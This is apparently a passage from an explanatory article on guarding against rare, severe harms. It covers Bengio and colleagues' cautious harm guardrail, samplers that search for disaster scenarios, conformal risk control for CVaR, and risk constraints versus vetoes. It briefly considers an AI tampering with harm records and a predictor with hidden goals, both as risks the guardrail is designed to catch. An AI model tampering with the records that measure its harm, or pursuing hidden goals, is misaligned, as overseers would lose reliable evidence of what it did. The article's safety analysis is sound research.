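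The true theory must be among those considered, with a prior probability above zero, and the system must calculate the probabilities correctly. The data don't have to be independent or come from a fixed distribution.

Suppose three theories start out equally likely, and the data then favour the first.

| Theory | Current probability | Predicted chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
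| B | 8% | 5% |
| C | 2% | 60% |

The average over the theories is 1.7%. With ε = 0.05, the list contains A and B, and the cautious estimate is 5%. But a 95% guarantee requires ε below 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.017. This puts C on the list and raises the estimate to 60%. With a million equally likely theories, ε would have to be below 0.00000005, so even very unlikely theories could block an action.

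Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simulated game with ten actions and up to 1,024 theories about their rewards. A reward above a set limit caused an explosion and ended the game. With a small ε, the guardrail blocked almost everything, which prevented most explosions but left little reward. Explosions were frequent when ε was close to 1. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like one that averaged over the theories, though it sometimes had both more explosions and less reward than the averaging one.

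Even a guardrail given the true theory often failed when it allowed a 10% risk per action. Over a full game of 25 actions at that limit, the chance of an explosion is 93%. Keeping the total below 1% would require a limit of about 0.04% per action.

Recorded harm may also differ from actual harm. As long as the records are accurate, no data can separate a theory about actual harm from one about recorded harm. Bengio and colleagues show that if ε is small enough, both theories are likely to stay on the list until the first recording failure. If the theory about actual harm counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail could then block the first attempt.

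Finding the most alarming plausible theory is a sampling problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest training networks to sample theories, perhaps at a low temperature. For this guardrail, a developer might train a GFlowNet to draw each theory in proportion to its current probability times the harm it predicts, so that alarming theories appear more often. If the sampler misses an alarming theory, the harm estimate may be too low.

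A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), instead proposes withholding an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm too far above the level predicted for withholding it. This allows for the possibility that refusing is harmful too. But log-odds measure relative changes, so a rise from one in a million to two in a million counts about the same as a rise from 1% to 2%. The paper's safety argument covers a predictor with hidden goals, but not errors caused by too little data, which the cautious estimate guards against.

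### Searching for disasters on purpose

A bank that tests its reserves wants a sampler that produces disastrous scenarios. *RePULSe* used this kind of sampler to find harmful language-model responses, and *Discovery of Diverse and Realistic Financial Tail-Risk Using Generative Flow Networks* uses one, a GFlowNet called GRID, to find large market losses. In each of 12 monthly steps, GRID changes six variables, including a stock index, a volatility index and a long-term interest rate. Another network, the oracle, then predicts the 12-month return of the S&P 500. The reward is 30 for a predicted fall of 30% and zero for any predicted rise.

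The researchers started GRID from market conditions before the dot-com, 2008 and COVID-19 crises and trained each oracle only on earlier data. They compared GRID with two reinforcement-learning methods, REINFORCE and soft actor-critic, and with sequential Markov chain Monte Carlo (SMCMC), which explores through random changes. Each method had 30 runs of 200 scenarios, and for SMCMC these were the best 200 of 2,000. Four other models scored the scenarios, and the table gives the median reward, then the 90th percentile.

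| Method | Dot-com | 2008 | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRID | 43 / 59 | 31 / 55 | 18 / 100 |
| REINFORCE | 32 / 66 | 19 / 57 | 24 / 99 |
| Soft actor-critic | 5 / 41 | 19 / 68 | 34 / 100 |
| SMCMC | 26 / 31 | 30 / 34 | 43 / 49 |

GRID had the highest median for two crises and the lowest for the third. Its scenarios followed the most varied paths for 2008 and COVID-19, but soft actor-critic's were more than twice as varied for the dot-com crisis. The researchers also compared each method's 50 riskiest scenarios with what actually happened. GRID's had the highest average correlation for two crises, at 0.27 and 0.43, while soft actor-critic's had the highest for 2008, at 0.38 against 0.28.

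The severity scores deserve little trust. For the dot-com and COVID-19 periods, the oracle predicted returns less accurately than guessing the average return would have. A reward of 100 would mean that the S&P 500 lost all its value, yet at least a tenth of GRID's COVID-19 scenarios received it. The reported tail figures also contradict their definitions. For 2008, GRID's 95th-percentile loss is 94.0, but the average loss beyond that point is reported as 38.3.

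The researchers argue that proportional sampling works well with a weak oracle, because GRID's scenarios often stayed varied or became more so as the oracle got worse. But the sampler could also produce varied scenarios if the oracle gave them all the same score, so although variety is a hedge against wrong scores, it doesn't make the scores informative.

GRID also limits monthly changes to sizes seen in the training data, which keeps scenarios believable but may exclude an unprecedented shock. Because GRID samples scenarios by severity rather than likelihood, the share that are crashes doesn't estimate how likely a crash is. A bank could still use the scenarios as a list of events to prepare for.

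### How much data a tail needs

Estimating how often disasters happen takes many ordinary, unselected samples. Only the worst ten of 1,000 samples contribute to CVaR at 0.01. If rewards are normally distributed, the standard error of that CVaR is about 4.6 times that of the mean, so it would take about 21,000 samples to estimate the CVaR as precisely as 1,000 samples estimate the mean.

The risk from rare disasters is harder to estimate. Suppose a robot collides on one trip in 1,000, each collision has a loss of 1,000, and every other trip has a loss of zero. The average loss over the worst 1% of trips is then 100. A test of 1,000 trips has a 37% chance of including no collisions, which gives an estimate of zero, and a 37% chance of including exactly one, which gives the correct estimate. Otherwise, the estimate is 200 or more.

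If a failure has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about exp(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure takes about 3/p tests. That is 3,000 tests for a failure rate of one in 1,000, and 3 million for one in a million. Each of Gong's trained planners completed 100 episodes with the point robot without entering the hazard, but by the same rule, that record is still compatible with entering it in 3% of episodes.

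### Certifying a tail bound

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) is a method for turning test results into a guarantee without assuming a particular distribution. The developer needs a setting λ, such as a robot's speed limit, for which a higher value never reduces the loss. They also need N test cases that played no part in training and a maximum possible loss B. They then choose the highest λ for which

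(B + L₁(λ) + … + L_N(λ)) / (N + 1) ≤ target

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on test case i. If the next case comes from the same source as the tests, its expected loss is at most the target. The maximum loss B stands in for the next case's unknown loss.

*Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) extends this guarantee to CVaR. The method chooses a threshold t using separate data and replaces every loss L, including B, with t + [L − t]₊/α. By Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, the mean of the new losses is never below the CVaR of the original losses, so keeping that mean under the target keeps the CVaR under it too.

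Controlling CVaR requires a larger sample than controlling the mean. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1 and the target is 0.1. For the mean, nine test cases are enough if none has a loss. For CVaR at 0.01 with t = 0, the maximum loss becomes 100, so the developer needs at least 999 cases without a loss. If one case has a loss of 1, the developer needs at least 1,999 cases. The guarantee also averages over all the test sets the developer might have drawn, so a developer with an unlucky set can certify a system that exceeds the target.

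Yeh and colleagues warn that adding such a control after training can hurt average performance. They include the calibration step in training instead, which improved average results in tests on tumour images and battery trading.

A change in the inputs breaks the guarantee, because the old tests no longer represent the next case. If the developer knows how much the frequency of each kind of case has changed, they can weight the tests to match. Suppose icy roads made up 1% of 1,000 tests but make up 20% of real trips. The ten icy tests then get a fifth of the total weight, and the whole set is about as informative as 215 unweighted tests. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also cautions that large weights may require more test cases.

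Retraining a sampler changes its outputs, so it causes the same problem. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the weights needed to reuse old outputs are hard to calculate in large spaces such as biological sequences. For a learned sampler, testing fresh outputs from the final version is safer than reweighting old ones.

A different approach makes no assumption about the inputs and adjusts λ after every observed loss. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with this method, the CVaR of the losses from the first T decisions exceeds the target by at most a constant divided by √T. The constant is so large that, with losses between 0 and 1, the paper's formulas guarantee an excess below 0.1 only after about 100,000 decisions at level 0.1, and about 660 million at level 0.01.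 These are worst-case figures, and real performance may be much better. But the method learns from losses that have already happened, so it suits repeated, recoverable failures better than a single irreversible one.

### A risk measure, a limit or a veto

CVaR is one way to express caution. Two others are a chance constraint, which limits the probability of failure, and a veto, which forbids an outcome altogether.

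| Route | Normal score | Possible failure | Mean | CVaR at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yard | 10 | 2% chance of hitting a bin, −10 | 9.6 | 2.0 |
| High street | 14 | 0.5% chance of injuring someone, −500 | 11.4 | −37.4 |
| Detour | 1 | None | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The high street has the best mean. A chance constraint that allows at most a 1% risk of collision rules out the yard, so the high street is still chosen. Because the constraint counts collisions without regard to severity, it excludes a route that risks damaging bins but allows one that risks injuring people. CVaR at 0.05 selects the yard. A veto on all collisions leaves only the detour. If only injuries are vetoed, the high street is ruled out and the yard is the better of the two remaining routes.

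A hard constraint therefore works better when the developer can name the unacceptable outcome. The developer doesn't have to decide how many points an injury is worth, and no payoff can outweigh one. If the high street's normal score rose above 58, CVaR at 0.05 would choose it despite the injuries. However, tests can't show that an injury is impossible, so a hard constraint has to rely on the design, such as keeping the robot off streets with pedestrians. If every route carries some risk, a hard constraint rules them all out. CVaR can still compare the routes, and it also covers bad outcomes that nobody has thought to forbid, as long as they lower the score.

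The choice of α is a value judgement, as Yoo and colleagues' example of the delivery company and the family suggests, but calculation can narrow it. In the example, maximising CVaR leads to the detour for α below about 0.044, the yard between 0.044 and 0.54, and the high street above that. Nobody has to justify 0.05 over 0.06, because both lead to the yard. The people who bear the risk can choose between the routes, and an engineer can then set α to match. A very small α isn't always the safest setting. At 0.01, the yard's CVaR is −10 whether the robot hits a bin on 2% of trips or 20%, so making such failures rarer within that range doesn't improve the CVaR.

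Excessive caution also does harm. If the robot is carrying blood to a hospital, a patient may die because of the detour, yet the detour will look safe if its score leaves out the delay. Including the delay in the score fixes this without replacing CVaR. Similarly, a guardrail can account for the harm of inaction by comparing an action with doing nothing.

No choice of α helps if the harm is missing from the reward. In the exploding game, every action's reward has the same spread around its average. If the averages were known, CVaR of the immediate reward would rank the actions as the mean does and cause just as many explosions. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail avoids this because it predicts harm separately from reward, which requires some data about harm.
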